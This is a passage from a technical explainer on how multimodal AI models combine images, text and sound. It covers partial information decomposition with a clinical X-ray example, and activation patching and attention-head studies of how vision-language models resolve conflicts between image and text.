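A source's Shapley value, such as the one Alavi and Williamson calculated for the EEG, combines the information that only that source provides with a share of the information that other sources also provide. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, measures these separately. It splits the information that two sources give about an outcome into redundancy, which both provide; a unique part for each source; and synergy, which is available only from the two together.

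### Mutual information and its parts

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the clinic's software flags half of its patients, an engineer who knows nothing about a patient has 1 bit of uncertainty about her flag. The mutual information between film and flag is 1 bit if the film always settles the matter, and zero if flagged and unflagged patients have the same kinds of film. In symbols,

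*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Y* beforehand and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains once *X* is known.

Let *X*<sub>1</sub> be the film, *X*<sub>2</sub> the doctor's note and *Y* the flag. Redundancy *R*, the unique parts *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub>, and synergy *S* have to satisfy

*I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *Y*) = *R* + *U*<sub>1</sub>,
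*I*(*X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*) = *R* + *U*<sub>2</sub>,
*I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*) = *R* + *U*<sub>1</sub> + *U*<sub>2</sub> + *S*.

These are three equations with four unknowns. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives *R* − *S*, so mutual information determines the difference between redundancy and synergy but not the size of either. Two sources with high redundancy and synergy can have the same three mutual information values as two sources with none.

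Most studies of multimodal models close the gap with a definition that Nils Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014. It rests on the idea that redundancy and unique information should depend only on how each source relates to the outcome by itself. Let *P* be the true distribution of films, notes and flags. Let Δ be the set of all distributions *Q* in which films relate to flags exactly as they do in *P*, and notes do too, while films and notes may relate to each other differently. Synergy is the information that disappears in the least informative of these alternatives:

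*S* = *I*<sub>P</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*) − min<sub>Q∈Δ</sub> *I*<sub>Q</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*).

The other parts are

*U*<sub>1</sub> = min<sub>Q∈Δ</sub> *I*<sub>Q</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *Y* | *X*<sub>2</sub>),
*U*<sub>2</sub> = min<sub>Q∈Δ</sub> *I*<sub>Q</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y* | *X*<sub>1</sub>),
*R* = max<sub>Q∈Δ</sub> [*I*<sub>Q</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>; *Y*) + *I*<sub>Q</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*) − *I*<sub>Q</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*)].

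The film's unique information is therefore the smallest amount it adds, across all the alternatives, for someone who already has the note. Solving one of the four problems also solves the other three, and none of the parts can be negative.

### Four cases with fair bits

In these cases, the film and the note each supply one yes-or-no sign that is equally likely to be yes or no.

| Case | Film alone | Note alone | Both | Redundancy | Unique to film | Unique to note | Synergy |
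|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One relevant source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the copied-bit case, the note repeats what the film shows, and the flag matches both. In the next case, the flag matches the film, and the note is unrelated to either. The exclusive-or case could be software that flags patients whose haze and crackles are on opposite sides. The location of either finding alone gives no information about the flag, but the two locations together determine it. The three equations are enough to solve all of these cases without the optimisation, because no part can be negative.

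The AND case is harder. The software raises a flag only if the film shows haze and the note mentions crackles. The two signs are independent and each occurs in half of the patients, so a quarter of patients get a flag. The initial uncertainty is therefore −¼ log<sub>2</sub> ¼ − ¾ log<sub>2</sub> ¾ = 0.811 bits, and both signs together remove all of it. If the film shows no haze, there is no flag. If it shows haze, the chance of a flag is 50%, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for half of the patients, or 0.5 bits on average. The film alone therefore gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, and so does the note.

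To find the synergy, imagine another clinic where haze and crackles always occur together. Half of its patients have both signs, half have neither, and the software flags half of those with both. Comparing only films with flags, or only notes with flags, gives the same figures as in the original clinic. However, the note adds nothing to the film here, so together they give only 0.311 bits. No other clinic with the same figures could have a lower total, because two sources together always give at least as much information as either one alone. The synergy is therefore 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits, and neither source has any unique information.

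Amit and colleagues use the same definition but describe AND as having little redundancy and some unique information, because a 0 in either input is enough to determine the output. This holds equally for both inputs, however, and gives neither of them unique information under this definition.

Their description would fit a different definition. Haze and crackles are independent here, so one could reasonably object that they share no information. Setting *R* to zero makes each sign's 0.311 bits unique and leaves 0.189 bits of synergy. The three equations also allow this answer, so the choice between the two depends on how one defines "shared".

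### Estimating the parts in large models

With yes-or-no signs, the search over Δ is a small calculation. A vision-language model represents an image and a question as long lists of numbers that hardly ever repeat, so nobody can simply count how often each combination leads to each answer. Paul Pu Liang and colleagues published two estimators in 2023, one for sources with a limited number of values and one, called BATCH, for long lists of numbers. BATCH works as follows:

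1. For a batch of cases and each possible answer, small neural networks score every pairing of an image with a text, including pairings that never occurred.
2. A procedure called the Sinkhorn algorithm repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of this table of scores until each source has the right relation to the answer. The table then describes one of the distributions in Δ.
3. Training adjusts the networks to make the joint information *I*<sub>Q</sub> as small as possible.
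4. The parts follow by subtraction. Synergy is the true joint information minus *I*<sub>Q</sub>, each source's unique part is *I*<sub>Q</sub> minus what the other source gives alone, and redundancy is the sum of what the two give alone, minus *I*<sub>Q</sub>.

If training stops before reaching the minimum, *I*<sub>Q</sub> is too large. This makes both unique parts too high and redundancy and synergy too low, all by the same amount.

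Amit and colleagues instead sort the lists of numbers into clusters, so that each source has only a few possible values. They then use an iterative method that they prove converges to the minimum. The result depends on the clusters rather than on the training.

### Twenty-six vision-language models

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applied BATCH to 26 open models with 0.5 billion to 90 billion parameters. The outcome *Y* was each model's choice among the listed answers, so the decomposition did not take into account which answer was correct.

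They ran each model on a question three times, with both inputs, with the image only and with the text only. To hide an input, they replaced its internal numbers with random noise with the same average and spread as that modality's numbers across the dataset. If a model gave the listed answers too little total probability, they replaced its prediction with an even split across those answers, so that weak guesses wouldn't be counted as information.

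The four datasets were MMBench (general questions about pictures), POPE (whether an object is present), Reefknot (how objects relate to each other) and PMC-VQA (medical images). Redundancy and vision-unique information were mostly small, so Xiu and colleagues focused on synergy and language-unique information. The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models, where 1 means two measures put the models in the same order.

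| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Language-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Xiu and colleagues call the first two datasets, MMBench and POPE, synergy-driven and the last two knowledge-driven. Language-unique information makes up more of the total on the knowledge-driven datasets, and the researchers describe it as more predictive of accuracy. It is more predictive on those datasets than on MMBench and POPE, but synergy still has a slightly higher correlation with accuracy on both knowledge-driven datasets, and 26 models are too few to draw conclusions from such small differences.

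The last column is the best evidence that synergy reflects use of the image, because it comes from actually removing the image. However, it is less independent of the first column than it looks. If the models all do about equally badly without the image, ranking them by accuracy lost is nearly the same as ranking them by accuracy.

The scoring could also have raised the correlations. An answer counted as correct only if its first token was the right letter, but some older models tend to reply in sentences. Those models get low accuracy scores, and they may also give the listed answers so little probability that their predictions become even splits between those answers, which contain no synergy.

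The word "synergy" also needs care here because the image-only run hides the question and answer options along with the rest of the text. A model that sees a car but no question has little basis for choosing between A, B, C and D, and in one example that Xiu and colleagues print, all four models split their probability evenly. By the first of the three equations, redundancy and vision-unique information add up to the information the image gives alone, so both were almost bound to be small. Most of what an image contributes to answering a question therefore counts as synergy, even when the question asks only about what the image shows.

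### Model families, layers and training

Across the datasets, the InternVL and Qwen families had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian had more language-unique information. On MMBench, synergy was 1.112 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 0.167 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. These figures barely changed when Xiu and colleagues summarised the inputs differently or moved the threshold for even splits.

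The labels describe family medians and may not fit every model in a family. On PMC-VQA, Cambrian's 34-billion-parameter model had about as much language-unique information as the small Qwen model (0.698 against 0.665) and less than the largest Qwen model (0.893).

Larger models within a family often had more synergy, but not always. InternVL2.5 was 7.3 points more accurate on the synergy-driven datasets with 8 billion parameters than with 2 billion, and synergy's share of the information was 36.8 points higher. Qwen2.5-VL was 1.3 points more accurate with 7 billion parameters than with 3 billion, but synergy's share was 6.3 points lower.

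Xiu and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the parts through a network. The lens applies the model's final output step to the values at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. Information about the answer appeared in the middle and late layers. Language-unique information then built up until the second-to-last layer and dropped sharply at the last one, where synergy jumped. The lens gave meaningful predictions for only four of the six models, and one of those lacked the final drop, though Xiu and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent. The output step is made for the last layer, so the lens itself could also have caused part of the jump there.

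They also repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5, which has two stages. The first stage trains only the component that translates image features for the language model, and all parts of the information stayed low. The second stage also trains the language model, using instructions about images, and both synergy and language-unique information rose. Synergy became the largest part in the 7-billion-parameter version, while language-unique information became the largest in the 13-billion-parameter version.

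### Is the question a source?

In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study three models that take video, sound and text, and include the question in the input in every run. They decompose *I*(*Y*; *V*, *A* | *T*), the information that video *V* and audio *A* give about the answer *Y* once the text *T* is known. When a model needs only the video to answer the question, the information it uses now counts as unique to vision.

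Fang and colleagues tested models with questions about music videos, including a set designed to require both sight and sound. Even on that set, vision-unique information was between 1.25 and 1.42, audio-unique information between 0.55 and 0.65, and synergy only between 0.21 and 0.32. Replacing the video with one from another case reduced accuracy far more than replacing the sound. They conclude that the models they tested combine sight and sound poorly.

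The questions may be partly responsible. Removing the sound lowered accuracy on the combined set by only 1.6 to 4 points, so most of the questions that a model could answer evidently didn't require both sight and sound. Redundancy was also close to zero (at most 0.004), which is surprising for music videos, since the sight and the sound of a violin both identify the instrument. An incomplete search by BATCH would lower both redundancy and synergy, but there is no evidence that this happened.

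Fang and colleagues also ran an analysis similar to Xiu and colleagues' on 20 vision-language models and six benchmarks, and found broadly the same patterns. They used the same estimator and four of the same benchmarks. The agreement shows that the results are repeatable, but not whether "synergy" is the right name for what the method measures.

### One model, two opposite results

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the model in which synergy came to dominate during training. On six kinds of question about photographs, they attribute about 82% of the information at the final layer to language alone and about 6% to vision alone. They find little synergy, though their figures for it disagree. It is below 2% in the abstract but between 2.5% and 11% in the table of final-layer values, depending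 on the kind of question.

The two studies probably disagree mainly because they define the sources at different points in the model. Xiu and colleagues use the image and the text as they enter the language model, while Wu and colleagues use the network's values at the image and word positions in each layer. By the final layer, attention has mixed image information into the word positions, where the method counts it as language, so their 82% is not evidence that the model ignores the image. Wu and colleagues themselves interpret the result as vision turning into language inside the network.

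Wu and colleagues tested the idea on the newer LLaVA-1.6 by blocking attention from the image to the question in every layer. They predicted more vision-unique information, more synergy and a larger total, but only two of the six kinds of question showed all three. On questions about how objects relate, language-unique information also rose, from 21.5 to 23.1 bits, although blocking the supposed route from image to language might be expected to lower it. They suggest that the later layers compensate.

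The two teams also define redundancy differently. Wu and colleagues use the original rule of Williams and Beer, which takes the smaller of the two sources' amounts of information about each possible outcome and averages these amounts. Suppose the outcome is a code recording whether haze is present and whether crackles are, with all four combinations equally likely. The film gives 1 bit about haze, and the note gives 1 bit about crackles. Because the Williams and Beer rule compares only the amounts, it gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. The definition of Bertschinger and colleagues gives 1 bit unique to each source, which seems closer to what most people would mean.

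Wu and colleagues also warn against relying on the absolute totals, because their method compresses the network's values several times before it calculates anything. They report 14 to 32 bits for each kind of question, although 20 bits are enough to pick out one answer among a million.

*GEOPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four names for another set of quantities. It looks for directions in a model's internal space that images and text share or that only one of them uses, then measures how closely the model's state along each direction relates to the correct answer. Synergy is the extra relation to the answer, outside the main directions for both images and text, that appears with matching images but not with mismatched ones. For the four question types reported, the four quantities add up to between 4.5 and 6 times the total information, so they can't be parts of it.

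These measures may still help compare types of question. The vision-unique measure was highest for questions that require looking at the image, at 1.34 times the total, compared with 1.13 to 1.17 for other types. Synergy was no higher for questions that require combining text and image than for those that only require looking at the image.

Kim and colleagues then amplified the vision-only directions while the models were running. With settings chosen by a fixed rule, average accuracy rose by 22 to 45 points in three closely related models, but by no more than 3.4 points in any of the other 19.

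### From many patients to one decision

Each part is an average over a population of cases, and very different decisions can have the same averages. Software that raises a flag if either haze or crackles are present has the same decomposition as the AND case, with 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. The two rules differ only in which value counts as yes, and information does not depend on those labels. Like the Shapley value, the four parts therefore can't show whether a patient's flag would remain without one of the signs.

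Changing the mix of patients also changes the parts, even if the software stays the same. If all of the clinic's patients had haze, the AND rule's output would always match the note. All the information would then be unique to the note, and synergy would be zero.

Xiu and colleagues nevertheless report the four parts for individual questions. In one, a model has to identify Massachusetts on a map. Gemma 3 preferred Vermont without the map and answered correctly with it. The map evidently changed the answer, but the decomposition shows high language-unique information and no synergy. Xiu and colleagues interpret this as the image overruling the text without combining with it. That may be right, but the map's effect is harder to see in the four numbers than in a comparison of the two answers.

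Fang and colleagues are more careful about single cases. They calculate a contribution from each training example but say that it isn't a true part under the definition, because it can be negative. They average it over 50 random batches because it depends on the other examples in the batch. They then used these contributions to decide which examples to emphasise in further training. Compared with training that treated all examples equally, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 62.0% to 64.3% for a Qwen model and fell from 56.2% to 54.3% for a Gemma model.

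Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* that even a correct decomposition of a question doesn't show how a model answers it. The model may guess from the wording even when the picture determines the answer. If the outcome being decomposed is the correct answer, the parts describe what an ideal reader could learn from the sources, whereas if it is the model's answer, they describe what the model's behaviour is associated with.

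Zhang and colleagues combine estimates for individual questions with the answers of many models given the image, the text, both or neither. They also had people judge whether 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks could be answered from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only the two together. They report that the combined method matches these judgments better than either kind of evidence alone. The judgments concern what a question requires, so a good match does not show what a particular model relied on.

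### A score built from unique information

Amit and colleagues turn the decomposition into a percentage for each modality by dividing its unique information by the sum of both unique parts:

*C*<sub>1</sub> = *U*<sub>1</sub> / (*U*<sub>1</sub> + *U*<sub>2</sub>).

For exclusive-or, this ratio is 0/0 and so undefined, even though the two sources fully determine the outcome. It is also undefined for AND and the copied bit, so of the four cases in the table, only the one with a single relevant source gets a score.

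They tested the score on two independent inputs with the same bell-shaped distribution, and report about 50% for each when the outcome is their sum or their product. But both inputs relate to the outcome in the same way, so the definition gives neither any unique information, just as with AND. The 50% must come from the clustering or from estimation errors of similar size for the two inputs. If the outcome is the first input plus 1.1 times the second, the second has all of the unique information, and its exact score would jump from undefined for the plain sum to 100%. Anyone who reads that percentage as a share of influence would conclude that the first input hardly matters.

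### Association and use

The parts measure association, as Xiu and colleagues say of their own results. In the copied-bit case, the software might read only the film, only the note, or both. Each patient's flag would be the same in all three situations, and so would the decomposition, with 1 bit of redundancy. If the software reads only the film, the note has no influence on the flag, but its text still predicts the flag perfectly.

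Hiding one input at a time, as Xiu and colleagues do, helps with this problem by showing what the system does with each source alone. An analysis that only records internal values and outputs, like that of Amit and colleagues, lacks this check. In the clinic, an engineer could give the software a film showing haze and a note describing clear lungs, a combination that never occurs in the records, and see whether the flag follows the film or the note.

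## Following the evidence inside a network

If the clinic's software receives a film that shows haze and a note that describes clear lungs, its answer reveals which source it followed, but not which parts of the network determined that choice. Engineers can look for those parts with activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, copy one internal value from the first run into the second, and measure how much the output changes.

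### Patching one conflicting case

Suppose that the clinic's vision-language model receives this contradictory pair and has to answer "pneumonia" or "clear". Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, measure such a contest by the margin between the two answers:

Δ = log P(answer that the image supports) − log P(answer that the text supports).

If the model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.30 and "clear" 0.60, the margin is log 0.5 = −0.69, so the note is ahead. Pan and colleagues then run the model twice more with the same question, once with only the image and once with only the text. In each run they record the output of every attention head at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer begins. Finally, they go back to the conflicting case and replace one head's output with its recorded value:

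*C*<sub>V</sub> = Δ(with the head's image-only value) − Δ,
*C*<sub>T</sub> = Δ − Δ(with the head's text-only value).

If the image-only value changes both probabilities to 0.45, the margin rises to 0 and *C*<sub>V</sub> is 0.69. A head's score is the average, over a set of conflicting cases, of the smaller of the two effects, with negative effects counted as zero.

Choosing the smaller effect matters a great deal for attribution. In this table, three hypothetical heads each add to the margin.

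| What the head passes on | Conflict run | Image-only run | Text-only run | *C*<sub>V</sub> | *C*<sub>T</sub> | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the film | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the note | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whichever is present, or a mixture of both | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A head that carries evidence from only one source scores zero, no matter how much it carries. The score identifies heads in which the two sources compete, which Pan and colleagues call *arbitration heads*. This suits their goal of controlling the outcome, but a list of these heads can omit some that delivered the film's evidence. Real heads will also be less clear-cut than these three.

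### Thirty heads that can settle a conflict

Pan and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of their benchmarks pairs 2,000 photographs with passages that contradict them. In one pair, the photograph shows a dark-haired person running, while the passage describes him standing still with a clipboard. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Input | Answers matching the image | Answers matching the conflicting text |
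|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 85.4% | – |
| Conflicting text alone | – | 87.9% |
| Image with text that agrees | 94.5% | – |
| Image with conflicting text | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Heavily blurred image alone | 65.1% | – |
| Heavily blurred image with conflicting text | 3.2% | 84.7% |

The blurred images are the most instructive. By themselves they still allow the model to answer correctly about two times in three, yet almost none of that survives once the conflicting text is present. An engineer who removed the blurred image from the conflicting pair would see few answers change and would conclude that the image had hardly any influence. That would be true of these decisions, but it would say little about how much the image could have supported. (Relying on a clear passage over a blurred picture may also be sensible when nobody has said which to trust.)

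To steer the model, Pan and colleagues used ten conflicting cases to select the 30 highest-scoring heads out of more than 1,000. In each selected head, they added an offset to the attention scores of tokens from the preferred modality and subtracted it from those of the other, before the network turned the scores into weights. Steering towards the image raised image-consistent answers from 47.3% to 79.5% and cut text-consistent answers from 42.2% to 5.3%. Steering towards the text gave 1.3% image-consistent and 86.8% text-consistent answers. Telling the model to answer from the image, without steering, gave 61.1% image-consistent answers. Steering the same 30 heads also worked on three other benchmarks.

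At the strength that Pan and colleagues chose, the offset multiplies the ratio of image attention to text attention in the top-scoring head by about *e*<sup>60</sup>, or 10<sup>26</sup>, effectively hiding the text from that head. The other thousand or so heads can still use the text, but deleting it altogether works slightly better when the goal is for the model to follow the image (85.4%). Pan and colleagues accept that using one modality alone is potentially a strong competitor. Keeping both inputs helps when they agree, so they also tried a version that compares the model's image-only and text-only predictions and steers strongly only when these differ, which requires extra runs.

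Steering 30 randomly chosen heads towards the image changed almost nothing (47.5%), and steering random heads from the same layers as the arbitration heads gave 54.8%, so the selection evidently matters. Steering every head gave 77.1%, nearly as good as steering only the 30 arbitration heads. Pan and colleagues take this as confirmation that effective steering depends on targeting the right heads. The result shows that those 30 are enough, but steering every head also steers them, so it doesn't show whether the others could do the same. Testing that would require steering all the heads except the 30.

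### Heads that favour or resist a false premise

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, study a narrower conflict, in which the question takes for granted something that the picture contradicts, such as an object that isn't there. Their margin runs the other way, from the false answer to the true one:

*L* = log P(false answer) − log P(true answer).

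They also take their patches from a different run, which keeps the picture but replaces the loaded question with a neutral one, rather than removing an input. If patching in a head's value from the neutral run lowers *L*, the head had been contributing to the error. If it raises *L*, the head had been counteracting the error, more strongly than it would under a neutral question. Pan and colleagues' score would miss many such heads because it ignores any head that pushes in only one direction.

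In all five models, the total driving effect was larger than the total resisting effect, by a factor of 1.51 on average. Resistance was also more concentrated, with the five strongest resisting heads supplying 27.2% of it, while the five strongest driving heads supplied 14.0% of the driving effect.

Jiang and colleagues then switched off groups of heads while the models answered 500 new cases. Switching off the driving heads reduced errors in every model. On object questions, the error rate fell from 44.4% to 22.4% in LLaVA-NeXT, but only from 28.8% to 22.5% in Qwen2.5-VL. Switching off the resisting heads raised the error rate, and switching off random heads left it about the same. The driving heads had been selected using questions about objects, but switching them off also reduced errors about attributes and relations.

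Some of these heads probably also contribute when there is no conflict. Jiang and colleagues built a tool that silences the driving heads only after a detector reports a conflict. With the tool, accuracy on neutral questions stayed within two points in three models but fell from 63.4% to 56.9% in LLaVA and from 73.5% to 68.8% in InternVL3. They suggest that the detector raises false alarms or that the heads are less specific to conflicts in those two models.

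A network can still represent a source that its answer ignores. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave models mismatched pairs, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked them to report the content of either the image or the caption. The models often reported the wrong one. Even so, small classifiers trained on the internal values could recover both the image's label and the caption's label with high accuracy after the early layers, and by the last layers they could tell almost perfectly whether the two agreed. The models' accuracy instead tracked how prominently the last layer represented the requested modality compared with the other (a correlation of 0.94).

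Hua and colleagues also scaled the outputs of individual attention heads to see how the model's answers changed. Some heads always promoted the caption, and others always promoted the image. A third group, which they call *router heads*, promoted whichever one the question asked about. Multiplying the output of one router head in Qwen2.5-VL by ten improved the model's answers about both modalities on nearly all of their datasets.

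### What the model sees and what it remembers

An image can also conflict with something the model learned in training. Removing inputs one at a time would never attribute any of the output to that learned fact, because the fact appears nowhere in the input.

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. The models did well when asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was. When asked what colour strawberries usually are, they were right only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time, because they tended to answer blue.

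To find out how models get the second question right when they do, Lietzow and colleagues kept the picture fixed, swapped internal values between the two questions, and measured how much of the difference each swap restored:

*R* = (Δ<sub>patched</sub> − Δ<sub>target</sub>) / (Δ<sub>source</sub> − Δ<sub>target</sub>),

where Δ now compares the usual colour with the visible one, the target is the run that receives the patch, and the source is the run that supplies it. A value of 1 means that a single patch reproduces the whole difference between the runs. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of heads stood out, mostly in the second half of the network. Switching off the group that promoted the switch between answers flipped 68% to 96% of the remembered answers to the visible colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the image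 by default and need a few particular heads to override it.

The size of this asymmetry depends on the comparison. The two runs differed only in the question, so the search was for heads that respond to the question. Lietzow and colleagues repeated it with the question fixed and the image varied, and switching off the heads they found flipped up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. The asymmetry kept the same direction, but the answers about the picture no longer seemed almost unaffected. The main analysis also covers only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which is at most 17.7% of the pictures for the smallest Qwen model.

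Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, showed models pictures that contradict common sense, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". They selected 20 attention heads that favoured the common-sense word and 20 that favoured the word matching the picture. Strengthening the first group's attention to the text and weakening the second group's attention to the image raised LLaVA-NeXT's preference for common-sense words from 27% of cases to 74%.

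### The route from image to answer

Other experiments block a route between tokens instead of replacing a value. In *attention knockout*, an engineer sets the attention scores from one group of tokens to another to minus infinity, so that nothing can pass directly between them, and checks whether the answer gets worse. Wu and colleagues used this method to test their layer-by-layer decomposition. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) extended it from text-only models to models that also take images. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) normally blocks a route in three neighbouring layers at a time, which shows at what depth the route matters.

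*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) applies knockout to Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which takes video and sound as input. When the researchers blocked the question's tokens from reading the video and sound in the middle layers, performance dropped sharply on every task. Blocking only the last position had almost no effect. The information from the video and sound evidently reached the answer through the question's tokens.

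If the clinic's model works similarly, the haze on the film first changes the internal values at words such as "pneumonia" in the question, and information from those words then passes to the last position. An engineer who looked only at the last position would miss the film's influence. The patching studies have the same limitation. Lietzow and colleagues intervene only at the last position and warn that their results may underestimate the role of parts of the network that act earlier.

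Ortu and colleagues found signs of a more direct route. At the last position, their picture-favouring heads gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 22% for the average head. The steering experiment suggests that the output depends on this attention. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it is unclear whether conflict itself opens the direct route.

Blocking a route can also improve an answer. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) reports that when video and sound conflicted, blocking the visual route in the deep layers helped models recover their understanding of the sound, though MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved less than others. The models already had access to the sound, but the video had been interfering with their use of it.

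### Separate circuits for images and text

A *circuit* is a small set of a network's components that can perform a task by itself. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model uses the same circuit when it gets the same information as a picture and as text. They tested three models on five kinds of task in both forms, including counting objects, doing arithmetic and naming the country of a landmark.

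For each task, they estimated every component's effect on the margin between the right answer and a wrong one. (Patching every component separately would have taken too long, so they used an approximation based on gradients.) They kept the highest-scoring components and replaced the values of all the others with values from a different prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the original margin that remains:

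*F* = (margin with only the circuit intact − margin with every component replaced) / (original margin − margin with every component replaced).

The researchers accepted the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, circuits contained 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images, and the text and image circuits shared only about 18% of their components. A list of the attention heads that matter in a text test would therefore be a poor guide to how the same model processes an image.

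Nikankin and colleagues then exchanged parts of the circuits. Exchanging the components that processed the question caused little loss, even though only 12% of them were the same. Exchanging the components that produced the answer also caused little loss, but exchanging those that processed the picture or the text itself did no better than inserting random components.

The internal values for the picture came to resemble those for the equivalent text, but mostly in late layers, after the rest of the network had used them. Nikankin and colleagues copied these late values back into earlier layers and ran the model again. This raised accuracy on the picture versions by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap to text. The same change usually helped less on text, so extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain. For at least some answers, the network had extracted useful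 information from the image too late to use it.

### What patching can establish

A well-controlled patch shows that a particular value can change a particular output. Lietzow and colleagues explain that inserting a value tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether it is necessary.

Neither result shows that the same head carried the evidence in an ordinary case. Ortu and colleagues checked this by hiding the image from their 20 picture-favouring heads at the last position and asking 1,000 ordinary questions about which objects were present. Accuracy stayed at 84% in one model and 87% in the other, whereas removing the image entirely reduced both to chance (50%), so heads that can reverse a decision under conflict may be dispensable without one. The researchers conclude that the heads are specific to conflicts, but the heads may also contribute normally,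 with other routes, such as the one through the question's tokens, making up for their loss.

Pan and colleagues' score can't be calculated for the woman's original case because her film and note both suggest pneumonia, so the margin would compare an answer with itself. An engineer could instead run the model on the woman's film and then on a film with clear lungs, also from City Hospital, while keeping the note and laboratory value the same. If copying a head's value from the second run into the first lowers the probability of pneumonia, that head carried something that differs between the films, which should mainly be the lungs. To look for heads that carry the hospital label, the engineer could repeat the test with the woman's own film and a copy with the hospital's name erased.

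Patching also doesn't show which modality was right. Pan and colleagues leave that choice to whoever sets up the task, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the image is correct. Steering the clinic's model towards the film could make it rely more on the hospital's name.

Backup pathways can hide a real contribution. If two heads both pass on the haze and either is enough, replacing one head's value with its value from a clear film changes nothing, just as removing one of two sufficient sources did. Lietzow and colleagues therefore switch heads off singly and in groups. Patching in the opposite direction also helps, because copying either head's value from the hazy film into the run with the clear film would raise the probability of pneumonia. Nikankin and colleagues' exchanges suggest that such duplication is common, since largely different components could perform the same function. Their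 circuits also leave up to a fifth of the margin unexplained, so there may be other pathways outside them.

Another difficulty is that a patched network may be in a state that no real input would produce. One head behaves as if there were no note, while the others have processed it. Setting a head's output to zero can be just as artificial, which is a reason to use values from another normal prompt instead, as Nikankin and colleagues do. When Ortu and colleagues intervened at a strength of 10, LLaVA-NeXT's description of a picture became the syllable "spr" repeated over and over. At 3, the highest strength in their main experiments, descriptions remained coherent, but the common-sense word's average rank among all possible next words fell from 3rd to 31st. It could still rank above the word that matched the picture, so an intervention can improve the margin between two answers while making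 the model unlikely to give either.

All of these methods require access to the network's weights, or at least the ability to read and change its internal values as it runs. The studies here used open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and Lietzow and colleagues caution that larger models may resolve conflicts differently. A clinic that uses a commercial model over the internet can usually swap films and notes but can't inspect or change the model's attention heads. It would have to rely on the provider to run the tests and to confirm that the tested model is the one that read the woman's film.

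## Tracing an answer to passages, images and moments

A clinic that uses a commercial model can't patch its attention heads, but it can ask the model to cite its sources. Suppose the woman's doctor adds a stethoscope recording and a treatment guideline to the file, and the model writes, "Crackles are audible on breathing in, and the film shows haze on the right [recording, 12–15 s; X-ray]." The doctor could take the citations to mean that these sources support the sentence, or that the model used them to write it. She can check for support by looking at the film and listening to those three seconds of the recording. She still won't know whether the model used the recording, because it could have gotten the mention of crackles from her note.

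Wallat and colleagues illustrate the problem with the answer "The capital of Germany is Berlin". One retrieved document states this, and another states only that Berlin has the best nightlife. Citing the nightlife document would be wrong because it doesn't support the answer. But a correct citation of the first document looks the same whether the model got the answer from that document or from its training.

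### Checking claims one at a time

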